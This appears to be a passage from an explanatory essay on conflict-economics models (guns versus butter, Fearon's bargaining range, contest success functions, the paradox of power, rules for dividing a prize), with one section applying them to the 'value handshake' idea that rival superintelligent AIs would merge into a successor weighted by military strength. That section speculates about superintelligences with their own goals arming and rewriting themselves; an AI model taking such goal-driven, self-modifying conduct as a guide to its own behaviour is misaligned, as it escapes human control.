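# Why rivals who settle still pay for arms: conflict-economics models and the case of superintelligent rivals

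## Why rivals who expect a deal still arm

Conflict economics studies people, groups and states that can take goods from each other as well as make them. In its standard model, guns versus butter, each side divides its resources between arms ("guns") and useful goods ("butter"), and the arms decide who gets the goods. Economists and political scientists have used such models since the late 1980s to study war, and also to study how two rivals who settle every dispute peacefully may still waste a large part of their resources on weapons. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that very capable AI systems with conflicting goals would settle too, by merging instead of fighting. The older models are a good starting point for asking whether these systems would also avoid spending resources on weapons.

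Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 units of resources. Each can turn a unit of resources into one unit of useful goods or one unit of arms. No court or police force has authority over them, and everything they produce is open to dispute. Both know a war would destroy part of it, so they expect to reach a deal. If neither makes arms, they produce 200 units of useful goods, and an even split gives each 100.

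Now suppose A is confident that B will buy no arms. A can put one unit into arms and, as the only armed party, claim nearly all of the remaining 199 units. B has the same temptation and can work this out just as easily. *Economics of Conflict*, a handbook survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), explains that in general a tiny quantity of arms wins nearly everything against an unarmed opponent, so each side would arm if the other did not, and two rivals would not both stay unarmed.

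Small, matched arsenals aren't stable either. Suppose that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of all the arms (the simplest formula in use), and that a peaceful deal divides the useful goods according to those odds. With 10 units of arms each, A and B make 180 units of goods and get 90 each. If A goes up to 20 units of arms, the total drops to 170, but A now holds two thirds of the arms and can claim about 113. The incentive to add arms weakens as the arsenals grow, because each further unit adds less to a side's share, and it disappears at 50 units each. The rivals then make 100 units of goods and get 50 each, and A would get about 49 if it moved to either 40 or 60 units of arms.

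Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. A and B would both be much better off with 10 units of arms each, or none, but neither can get there alone. To maintain their armed peace, they gave up 100 units of useful goods, half of everything they had. This is a deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody receives.

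### Two different puzzles

Most writers on war start from a different question, which is why rational sides ever fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon put this question in the form that most later writers use. War destroys value, so both sides could in principle do better by agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war would produce. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from reaching that agreement, not just why someone found war attractive.

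In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each player (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from about 31–69 to 69–31. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. The result requires only that the prize is divisible, that neither side likes risk, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently.

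Why, then, do wars happen? Fearon accepts two main answers.

The first is private information. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Rational players with the same facts should not disagree like that, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, because a side that looks stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal. Secrecy can also backfire by leading a rival to underestimate an army. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish on the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Nish wrote that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and suggested that the Japanese army's habit of concealment may have been the reason.

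The second answer is that rivals may be unable to commit to a deal. Even a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail if one of them would later have a reason to break it. The standard example is preventive war. A rising power would like to promise its declining neighbour fair treatment in ten years, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because states can usually pay each other, link issues or take turns.

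The argument so far concerns the choice between war and peace, and it takes the odds of victory as given. In the $100 example, the two players start with an even chance of winning, and the example leaves out whatever they spent to get it. Including that spending raises a second puzzle, which is why rivals who expect a deal still arm. Suppose A buys enough arms to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. War is now worth $40 to A and $20 to B, so A's share in an acceptable deal moves from a range of $30–70 to $40–80. A has gained even though neither side has fought or expects to, because any acceptable deal must now reflect the new odds.

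So removing both of Fearon's causes of war need not stop the arming. If A and B can inspect each other's arsenals perfectly and will keep any division they sign, they have no reason left to fight, but each still wants the larger arsenal on the day the talks open. To save the 100 units, they would need a separate promise not to buy arms in the first place.

### The two-stage game

The order of events matters in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, which is a game with two stages. In stage 1, the rivals choose their arms separately and at the same time. In stage 2, now armed, they negotiate over the useful goods. If they agree, they divide the goods. If the talks fail, they fight and the winner takes whatever is left. Either rival can start a war alone, so peace requires both to agree. Skaperdas (2005) calls the two possible outcomes a "cold" war and a "hot" one in *Anarchy*, a less technical account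 of the same models.

A side's disagreement point is what it would expect to get if bargaining failed. Suppose the share of goods that would survive a war, φ, is 0.8. If A and B have 50 units of arms each and 100 units of goods between them, they would be fighting over 80 units at even odds, so each has a disagreement point of 40. Neither will accept a deal worth less than that. Splitting the goods evenly without a war gives each side 50, so both prefer it to fighting, and in this simple setting they will agree to it.

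The deal saves the 20 units that a war would have destroyed, but not the 100 units the rivals had already spent on arms. In this example, arming wastes five times as much as war would. The ratio depends on the numbers chosen, and rivals spend less on arms when an advantage in arms has less effect on who wins a war, but war is not necessarily the larger waste.

Rivals who expect a deal still arm in stage 1 because their arms affect the terms they can get in stage 2. Each side's arms raise its own disagreement point and lower the other's, and a negotiator with a better fallback can hold out for more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that when the deal simply follows the odds of victory, the rivals buy exactly as many arms as they would if they were certain to fight.

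Arms also enforce the settlement in this game, because no outside authority will. The same arms that won A its 50 units deter B from trying to seize those units later. So even rivals who regret the waste can't simply scrap their arsenals after signing.

A and B could hold talks before stage 1 and agree not to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a credible agreement would save the two sides all the resources they would otherwise put into arms, but that this shared gain is not enough to bring the agreement about. Under anarchy, which to economists means that no higher authority enforces contracts, a promise not to arm leaves A with the same temptation as before, because one unit of arms would let it claim 199 units of goods.

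The model is crude. It treats each rival as a single mind with a single purpose, lets them meet only once, and assumes that they care about average winnings and not about risk. If the rivals dislike risk, peace becomes more attractive, because each will prefer a certain half to an even chance of everything. Peace is also more attractive when goods are worth more in balanced combinations. In Skaperdas's example, a victor conquers land whose people have fled and ends up with too much land for its workers, while the loser has too little. Both considerations favour a deal between rivals who are already armed, but the rivals still don't recover what they spent on arms.

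### Where the models came from

As far as Garfinkel and Skaperdas know, the Norwegian Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice between producing and taking, in his 1954 book *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*. Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions are so much richer than others without assuming that their people behave differently. The University of Oslo's page on his work, *Main research areas*, credits the book with anticipating later research on strategic behaviour between countries and on rent-seeking (spending resources to capture wealth instead of creating it). Haavelmo's statistical work changed economics, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas judge that his work on taking had no discernible impact.

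Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman revived the subject more than thirty years later. Hirshleifer published a first model of the trade-off in 1988, and in 1989 coined the term "technologies of conflict" for the formulas that turn both sides' arms into chances of winning. Researchers soon asked whether rivals could avoid arming. In *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium*, Garfinkel (1990) modelled nations that deal with each other repeatedly, so that a side that arms today can expect retaliation tomorrow. She found that such threats, which might have taken the place of a court, generally will not support disarmament.

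In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) gave the clearest early statement that arming and fighting are separate. He showed that parties can avoid conflict even when they meet only once and no one enforces property rights, though one side may dominate the other in the cooperation that results. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) studied two states that repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. He found conditions under which neither ever attacks, and traced how their spending changes with circumstances while that peace lasts.

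Later work combines Powell's and Fearon's questions. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also influence how they resolve disputed issues. The states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, a limit that arises within the model. Garfinkel and Syropoulos add trade between the rivals in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (2025). In another paper, they describe a line of results in which arming for leverage in negotiations can prevent war in the short run, but the inability to commit can still undo the peace later, particularly if winning a war today brings a lasting advantage.

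### Value handshakes

Advanced AI systems might come close to being able to read each other's minds and rewrite their own, which states cannot do. The idea of a value handshake builds on this possibility. LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI, describes it as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human. It bases this description on a passage from Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed*.

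Alexander imagines that humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two AIs meet and fight, either might be wiped out, and even the winner might be left too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also destroy everything as a deliberate strategy. And if both can predict who would win, fighting becomes "redundant and kind of stupid". They could divide the universe by treaty instead. Alexander's more attractive option is for both to rewrite themselves as a single successor, agreed in advance, that pursues both goals in proportion to the original AIs' strength. If the paperclip AI had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the successor would give paperclips 60 percent of the weight and thumbtacks 40 percent. It could then use each resource for whichever goal it suits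 best, without trading, and face outside threats as a single power.

Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes that Alexander published the post on April Fool's Day, which gives it some deniability. The page still treats the idea as serious, but questions whether all superintelligences would end up as the kind that merges, since an AI may keep a descendant of its original way of making decisions through every round of self-improvement.

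The handshake looks like a strong remedy for Fearon's two causes of war, private information and the inability to commit. Two AIs that know and agree on the odds have no private information left to cause a war, and once they replace themselves with a common successor, no separate parties remain to break the deal. Human rivals are much worse placed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same two causes to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that both, especially the inability to commit, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

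The merger may not spare the two AIs the cost of a military buildup, though Alexander counts that among the costs of war it would avoid. The merger's terms depend on strength or the chance of military victory, and in the two-stage game both come from the buildup. In the 60–40 example, if the thumbtack AI could have reached even odds by spending more on weapons before the meeting, the 60–40 rule gave it a reason to do so, and gave the paperclip AI a reason to arm in response.

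In the running example, if A and B merge at the outset, their successor starts with 200 units to use for the goals of both. If they first arm to 50 units each and then merge on equal terms, it starts with 100 units and a stock of weapons with no target, some of which it may be able to convert to other uses. It gives each rival's goals the same weight in both cases. To keep all 200 units, the rivals would have to bind themselves before they arm, or merge on terms that extra arms cannot change. Would rivals who can read each other and bind themselves avoid arming as well as war, or only war?

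## How to calculate what two rivals spend on arms

A and B each stopped at 50 units of arms because we assumed that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. Under other assumptions they would buy different amounts, or none. To calculate arming, economists choose a formula for each side's chance of winning, given both sides' arms, then look for a pair of arsenals at which neither side gains by changing its own.

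### Turning arms into odds

A contest success function is a formula that takes both sides' arms and gives each side's chance of winning. Conflict economists mostly use the ratio form. If A has *G*<sub>A</sub> units of arms and B has *G*<sub>B</sub>, A's chance of winning is

*p*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*G*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *G*<sub>B</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of arms, which is how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. If A has twice as many arms as B, A wins 59 percent of the time when *m* is 0.5, 67 percent when *m* is 1 and 80 percent when *m* is 2. When *m* is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance of winning, even if one has more arms. As *m* grows without limit, the chance that the side with more arms wins approaches 100 percent. Skaperdas suggests that *m* was higher for the large armies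 and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the difference form, also known as the logistic form:

*p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*G*<sub>B</sub> − *G*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

Here *k* takes the place of *m*, and the odds depend on the gap between the arsenals. If *k* is 0.04, a lead of 10 units gives A a 60 percent chance of winning, whether the arsenals are 20 and 10 or 60 and 50. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, the same lead gives A 67 percent with the small arsenals and 55 percent with the large ones.

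Jia and Skaperdas (2011) set out two ways to justify both forms in *Technologies of Conflict*. The first supposes that each side's performance in battle depends on its arms and on luck, and that the better performance wins. If luck multiplies the effect of arms, the result is the ratio form. If luck is added to arms, it is the difference form. (Both results need particular assumptions about how luck is distributed.) The second way starts from a rule about what should leave the odds unchanged. The ratio form follows if doubling both arsenals should leave them unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to both should. So one way to choose is to ask whether a lead of ten tanks matters as much between armies of a thousand tanks as between armies of twenty. In most wars it surely doesn't, which favours the ratio form.

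Hirshleifer's case for the difference form starts with the ratio form's prediction that an unarmed side loses everything to any armed opponent. He thought this unrealistic, because a victor has to find and carry off the spoils, which takes effort even when nobody resists. Under the difference form with *k* = 0.04, an unarmed side facing 50 units of arms still expects about 12 percent of the prize, so surrender can make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 on arms, while the other spends nothing and keeps nearly 7 percent of the prize.

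Hirshleifer also argues that reinforcements should matter most when the armies are nearly equal, because overtaking the enemy brings an enormous gain. The logistic curve is steepest at equality, while the ratio curve is always steepest before the armies are equal. He cites as evidence T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, whose curves are generally steepest close to equality. Hirshleifer concludes that the ratio form suits idealized conditions, such as an open battlefield and full information, and that the difference form suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

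The choice of form strongly affects whether rivals arm at all. The temptation to buy one unit of arms and claim 199 units of goods exists only under the ratio form and others like it. Under the difference form, the first unit of arms raises A's chance only slightly above 50 percent, which may not justify buying it. In Hirshleifer's example with a prize of 100 and *k* = 0.04, neither side spends anything and each expects 50. In the running example, where arms come out of production, A and B stay unarmed under the difference form if *k* is 0.01 or less. Above that, each buys 100 − 1/*k* units, so *k* = 0.02 brings them back to 50 units each. Rivals without a court or police force therefore arm only if a small advantage in arms brings a large enough gain.

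Two further forms deal with things that the basic ones leave out. One gives a side an advantage that does not come from its arms:

*p*<sub>A</sub> = *aG*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*aG*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*G*<sub>B</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

If *a* is 0.6, A wins 60 percent of the time with equal arms. This can represent the advantage of a defender, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas say defenders typically but not always have. In the running example with *m* = 1, A reduces its arms slightly, to about 45 units, but B buys about 55 to make up for its disadvantage. Together they still spend 100, so A's advantage doesn't reduce total spending, but it gets A 55 of the remaining 100 units of goods.

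The other form allows a draw. In its simplest version,

*p*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> / (*s* + *G*<sub>A</sub> + *G*<sub>B</sub>)

and the chance of a draw is *s* divided by the same sum. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of *s* as the arms of a third party, Nature, whose victory is a draw. Many real battles do leave the two sides roughly where they were. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, connects formulas of this kind to others in which a side has a head start.

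The possibility of a draw can reduce or increase arming, depending on what a draw is worth to the rivals. Suppose *s* is 20. If a draw leaves A and B with the goods each made, they buy 40 units of arms each instead of 50. If a draw ruins both, they buy nearly 54 each, because arms also help them avoid a draw.

### Solving for the arms

The standard calculation uses the basic ratio form. Two rivals with *R* units of resources each produce 2*R* − *G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub> units of useful goods, and A's expected payoff, in a war or in a deal that follows the odds, is its chance of winning times that total:

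*V*<sub>A</sub> = *p*<sub>A</sub> × (2*R* − *G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub>)

One more unit of arms raises A's chance of winning the goods. It also removes one unit of goods from the total, which costs A only *p*<sub>A</sub> of a unit, since A expects only that fraction of the total. A should keep buying arms until the gain and the cost are equal. Economists call this the first-order condition:

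(increase in *p*<sub>A</sub> per unit of arms) × (2*R* − *G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub>) = *p*<sub>A</sub>

For the ratio form, calculus gives the increase in *p*<sub>A</sub> per unit of arms as *m* × *p*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) / *G*<sub>A</sub>. Since the rivals are identical, both end up with the same quantity of arms, *G*, and a chance of one half. The increase is then *m*/4*G*, the goods amount to 2(*R* − *G*), and the condition becomes

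(*m*/4*G*) × 2(*R* − *G*) = 1/2

This simplifies to *m*(*R* − *G*) = *G*, and so to

*G* = *mR* / (*m* + 1)

With *R* = 100 and *m* = 1, this again gives 50 units each. One more unit of arms would then raise A's chance of winning by about half a percentage point. With 100 units of goods at stake, that is worth half a unit, exactly what A gives up by adding it.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Arms bought by each side | Useful goods produced | Goods given up for arms | Payoff to each side |
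|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 33.3 |

The more decisive arms are, the more the rivals waste, although the odds are 50–50 in every row. In this model, the fraction wasted, *m*/(*m* + 1), doesn't depend on *R*. When *m* is 1, A and B spend half their resources on arms, and they would still spend half if each had a thousand times as much.

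Part of the waste arises because each side shifts some of the cost of its arms onto the other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also solve a simpler model, in which the prize is fixed at 2*R* and each side pays in full for its own arms. Each side then spends *G* = *mR*/2. With *m* = 0.5, that is 25 units each instead of 33.3. With *m* = 1, both models give 50, because paying in full reduces the incentive to arm, but a prize that doesn't shrink as the arsenals grow increases it by the same amount.

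### When the rivals are unequal

Now suppose A has 140 units of resources and B has 60, with *m* still at 1. Both buy 50 units of arms, even though A has more resources. A then makes 90 units of goods and B makes 10, but each gets 50.

The two sides spend the same amount on arms because they are fighting over a common pool. One more unit of arms removes one unit from that pool whoever buys it, and when the arsenals are equal, it improves either side's odds by the same amount. The answer depends only on the rivals' combined resources, which are still 200. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power in 1991. His explanation was that a poorer side gains relatively more from taking than from producing, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into arms. In the strong form of the paradox, which applies here, the two sides end up equal, while in the weak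 form the gap between them only narrows.

A difference in productivity has an even stranger effect. Let both sides have 100 units of resources again, but let A turn each unit into two units of useful goods while B still gets one. Without arms they would make 300 units of goods. Each unit of arms now costs A two units of goods and costs B only one, so B has the stronger reason to arm. In the calculation, the cost side of A's first-order condition doubles. Dividing one side's condition by the other's gives

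*G*<sub>B</sub> / *G*<sub>A</sub> = (A's productivity / B's productivity)<sup>1/(*m* + 1)</sup>

With *m* = 1, the ratio of B's arms to A's is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. A buys 43.9 units of arms and B buys 62.1. A makes 112.1 units of goods, about three quarters of the total, and B makes 37.9. Together they make 150 units, so half of the possible output is again lost. A's chance of winning is 41.4 percent, which gives it 62.1 units of goods and leaves B with 87.9.

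Doubling A's productivity from B's level still raised A's payoff, but by only 12 units, while B's rose by 38. Skaperdas describes work by Gonzalez (2003) on cases where the more productive side loses from an improvement. A country in that position would turn down a better technology even if it were free, and Gonzalez thinks this may explain why some technologies in history were adopted slowly or refused.

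Skaperdas's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* introduced the result that, other things being equal, a side has less power the more its resources are worth in production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that a 1997 paper by Skaperdas and Syropoulos extended the result to a broad class of contest success functions and to more general kinds of production. Skaperdas gives the historical example of Central Asia's tribal federations, which repeatedly conquered richer and more settled states, but he warns against taking the result literally, since productive societies are sometimes more powerful.

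The example assumes that A's extra skill is of no use for arms, but a rival twice as good at making useful goods would probably be better at making weapons too. Dropping that assumption helps A less than one might expect. If A is twice as good at both, it is in the same position as a rival with 200 units of resources facing one with 100. The paradox of power then applies, and each side has 75 units of arms and gets 75 units of goods.

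### Where the calculation breaks down

The paradox of power holds only while both sides have enough resources for the arms they want. With *m* = 1, the poorer side must have more than a third of the richer side's resources. If A has 160 units and B has 40, B would like more than 40 units of arms, so it puts everything into arms and makes no goods. A puts about 49 units into arms, makes about 111 units of goods and expects to keep about 61 of them. B expects to get the other 49 or so, which is more than the 40 it could have made in peace. A ends up with more than B, but only by about a quarter, despite starting with four times the resources.

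The results for unequal rivals also depend on how the two sides' products combine. So far, A's goods and B's goods have simply added up. Suppose instead that they are worth more together, as with labour and land, so that total output is twice the square root of A's contribution times B's. Two equal rivals still buy 50 units of arms each. But if A has 140 units of resources and B has 60, A now buys about 59 units of arms and B about 34, and A gets 64 percent of the output. B can no longer put nearly everything into arms, because without its contribution there would be little to fight over. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that, according to Skaperdas and Syropoulos, the side with more resources has more power in a wide range of such cases. The equal split between unequal rivals is thus a special result, but the waste persists, with about half of the possible output still lost in this example.

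Rivals who dislike risk have more reason to avoid a war, but they may arm more heavily if they expect to fight one. Suppose each side values its winnings by their square root, so that four times the goods is only twice as good. If the winner takes everything and *m* is 1, each side buys 67 units of arms instead of 50. Buying more arms shrinks the pool of goods, but this matters less to a side that gets little extra satisfaction from a larger pool than the danger of ending up with nothing. If the rivals avoid war and divide the goods in proportion to their odds of winning, each side still buys 50.

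Some formulas have no pair of fixed arsenals at which both sides would stop. One example is the difference form with *k* = 0.04, a fixed prize of 200, and each side paying for its own arms. The best reply to an unarmed opponent is to buy 44 units of arms, the best reply to 44 is 88, and the best reply to 88 is 132. Against 132, another step up would cost more than it could win, so the best reply is to buy nothing. The opponent then no longer needs 132 units and would go back to 44, which starts the cycle again.

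Rivals in this position have to randomize how much they arm, with some amounts more likely than others, because an opponent who can predict a fixed plan can exploit it. The same is true in many games where the larger force wins for certain. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes the best known of these, Colonel Blotto, in which two sides spread limited forces over several battlefields.

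For a long time, this made the difference form awkward to use. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) has since solved the model in full. If the rivals can randomize their spending, there is always exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms: peace, submission, insurgency or war. The difficulty also depends on who pays for the arms. In the running example, the same formula with *k* = 0.04 has a stable solution in which each side buys 75 units. Because the arms there come out of a shared pool, a side that has fallen behind loses less by buying another unit and has more reason to catch up.

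### What battle data can tell

In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions. There are now a few, mostly from a data set of battles since 1600 that Dupuy's institute compiled. Hwang (2009), in *Contest Success Functions*, built a formula that has the ratio and difference forms as its two extremes, and fitted it to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Jia and Skaperdas report that the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles. The Second World War records can't be used to compare the two forms, because they give only the ratio between the two sides' combat power, and the difference form requires the actual amounts.

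Rotte and Schmidt used the same source in *On the Production of Victory* (2002), which covers battles from 1600 to 1973. Their results give some idea of how decisive troop numbers are, although they did not estimate a ratio form. In the figures that Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by about 2.2 to 1 on average, and raising that ratio by one added about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. Better leadership added 45 points and better morale 27, while better technology had no detectable effect.

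If the attacker's chance of winning was near even, the effect of numbers converts roughly to an *m* of 0.5. The military historians who scored leadership and morale for the underlying data knew who had won, so they may have given the winners too much credit. Jia and Skaperdas cite a study suggesting that this bias is not severe.

Other problems are harder to fix. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest functions* (2013) that nobody can directly observe how much each side put into a contest, so researchers use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties. The course of the fighting also changes how much each side commits. An army that is clearly winning may hold back its reserves, which makes force look less useful than it was. Some economists have modelled the destruction itself instead. In *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (2023), Vandenbroucke fitted a model of attrition to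 the Pacific War and reproduced the pattern of shipping losses on both sides quite well, but such a model does not estimate *m*.

Even a good estimate of *m* from battles would probably be too low for a whole war. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each battle wins a best-of-nine series about 62 percent of the time, because luck tends to even out over several battles while the advantage remains. If wars work at all like that, rivals deciding how much to arm should use a higher *m* than that of a single battle, and they will waste more on arms than the battle estimate implies.

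## How the rule for dividing the prize changes arming

The calculations so far assumed that a peaceful deal follows the odds, so that a side with a 60 percent chance of winning a war gets 60 percent of the goods. A and B could settle on other terms. Given their arsenals, neither will accept a deal it finds worse than war, but this usually leaves many possible deals, and a division rule picks one of them. Both sides buy arms with the rule in mind, so a different rule can change how much they spend, even if equal rivals would get half of the goods under either one.

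### How much room a deal has

As in the earlier example, both rivals can gain from a deal because a war would destroy some of the goods. If equally armed rivals have 100 units of goods between them and a war would destroy half, both prefer any deal that gives each more than 25.

The range is just as wide if the rivals dislike risk and war destroys nothing. Suppose each rival values goods at the square root of their quantity. All 100 units are then worth 10, and an even chance of getting them is worth 5, the same as 25 units for certain.

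Goods that are worth more together have a similar effect. Suppose A and B are contesting 100 units of land, each has 50 workers, and a side's output is the square root of its land times its workers. If they divide the land equally, each produces 50. If they fight, the winner produces only about 71 because it has too few workers for all the land, and the loser produces nothing. If each side is equally likely to win, it expects about 35 from a war, even if the fighting does no damage.

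Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, considers prizes that are worth more whole, such as a valley that does better with one irrigation and transport system than with two. If dividing the valley would lose enough of its value, both sides may prefer to gamble on fighting for all of it. In most of the cases he examines, though, armed rivals have good reason to settle.

### Dividing by the odds or splitting the surplus

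Suppose first that A and B expect a war, which will leave only a fraction φ of the goods. A's first-order condition from the previous section then becomes

(increase in *p*<sub>A</sub> per unit of arms) × φ × (2*R* − *G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub>) = φ × *p*<sub>A</sub>

Since φ multiplies both sides, it cancels, leaving the original condition. The same condition applies to a deal that divides the prize according to each rival's odds of winning, so the rivals buy the same arms whether they expect that deal or a war. If war destroys half of the goods, another unit of arms improves A's chance of winning a prize half as large. But A also loses half as much by giving up a unit of goods for those arms, since war would have destroyed half of that unit anyway.

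The other rule gives each side what it would expect from a war, and then divides equally whatever the two save by not fighting. Economists call this splitting the surplus. If *X* is the quantity of goods, A would expect *p*<sub>A</sub>φ*X* from a war, and the two sides save (1 − φ)*X* by avoiding it. A's share of the goods is therefore

φ*p*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − φ)/2

This is an average of A's odds and an even split, with a weight of φ on the odds. A's condition for how much to arm becomes

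(increase in *p*<sub>A</sub> per unit of arms) × φ × (2*R* − *G*<sub>A</sub> − *G*<sub>B</sub>) = A's share

This time φ appears only on the left. Arms affect only part of A's share, but each unit of goods given up for arms costs A its full share of that unit, because there will be no war to destroy it. For equal rivals, the condition simplifies to φ*m*(*R* − *G*) = *G*, which gives

*G* = φ*mR* / (φ*m* + 1)

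Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive both results. With 100 units of resources each, *m* = 1 and φ = 0.5, the outcomes are:

| What the rivals expect | Arms bought by each side | Useful goods produced | Goods each side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| A deal that follows the odds | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A deal that splits the surplus | 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 |

Avoiding the war is worth 25 units to each side, and splitting the surplus instead of following the odds is worth almost 17 more. Suppose both rivals have 33.3 units of arms. If A bought 10 more, its chance of winning would rise to about 57 percent and the goods would shrink to 123. If the deal followed the odds, A would get nearly 70 units instead of 66.7, so it would buy the arms. If they split the surplus, A's share would rise only to 53 percent and it would get less than 66 units, so buying the arms would leave it worse off.

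Under this rule, rivals arm less in peace when a war would be more destructive. Each side buys 44 units of arms if 80 percent of the goods would survive a war, but only 17 if 20 percent would. The more a war would destroy, the more the rivals save by avoiding it, and they divide those savings equally regardless of who has more arms.

The model takes φ, and therefore the destructiveness of war, as given. In practice, a war may be destructive because both sides have paid for weapons that make it so. The formula leaves out that expense, so it does not show that more destructive weapons save money.

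Economic theory gives some reason to expect the second rule, splitting the surplus. If the rivals don't mind risk and can divide the goods without loss, every standard symmetric theory of bargaining leads to this rule, and rivals who take turns making offers would come close to it. Skaperdas considers it the best justified of the rules he compares. Division by the odds is easier to describe, and it underlies Alexander's value handshake, where each AI's weight in the merger is set by its chance of winning.

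### When expecting peace brings more arms

The result that dividing the prize by the odds leads to exactly as much arming as war depends on where the arms come from. In the running example, they come out of the goods A and B will later fight over or divide. Skaperdas also works out a case with a fixed prize, where each side's arms come out of resources that are safe from the war. The war's destruction then reduces what arms can win but not what they cost.

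With a prize of 200, *m* = 1 and φ = 0.5, rivals who expect a war buy 25 units of arms each. Rivals who expect to divide the prize by the odds buy twice as many, 50 units each, because the whole prize will still be there to divide. After paying for their arms, they still have 50 each, compared with 25 in a war. If they expect to split the surplus, they buy 25 each, the same as for war, and end up with 75. If they expect an even split regardless of arms, they buy none and get 100 each.

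Skaperdas treats all of these as one family of rules that differ in how much weight they put on the odds. The weight can also represent uncertainty about which rule will apply. If A and B think there is a 70 percent chance that the talks will follow the odds and a 30 percent chance of an even split, they arm as if the rule put a weight of 0.7 on the odds. So rivals may arm somewhat less if they merely come to think an even split is more likely.

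Large differences in strength also make arming for peace more expensive. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, separate what a side buys in advance, such as equipment and organization, from what it spends only if it fights. Equal rivals buy the same amount in advance whether they expect a fight or a deal that splits the surplus. Unequal rivals don't. Take a prize of 100 and suppose that A's efforts count three times as much as B's. For one middling value of how much advance spending matters, the model gives these results:

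| What the rivals expect | A's advance spending | B's advance spending | A's chance or share | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fight | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 72.9 | 0.1 |
| A deal | 9.4 | 9.4 | 75% | 65.6 | 15.6 |

B buys almost no arms if it expects a fight, since it will probably lose and will also have to pay for the fighting. If it expects a deal, it has no fighting to pay for, and arms become a good investment. A then has to spend slightly more in response and still gets a smaller share. In this example, A would therefore be better off if it could rule out negotiation before either side armed, even though a fight leaves the two sides worse off in total. Once they have armed, both prefer a deal.

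### Three ways to share the gains from peace

In the simple running example, several well-known theories of fair bargaining give the same answer, because a unit of goods taken from A is worth as much to B as it was to A. They give different answers when extra goods are worth less to a side that already has a lot. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three rules in this second case. In its model, rivals contest a piece of land and divide their workers between making arms and farming. More land always raises a side's output, but each addition raises it by less.

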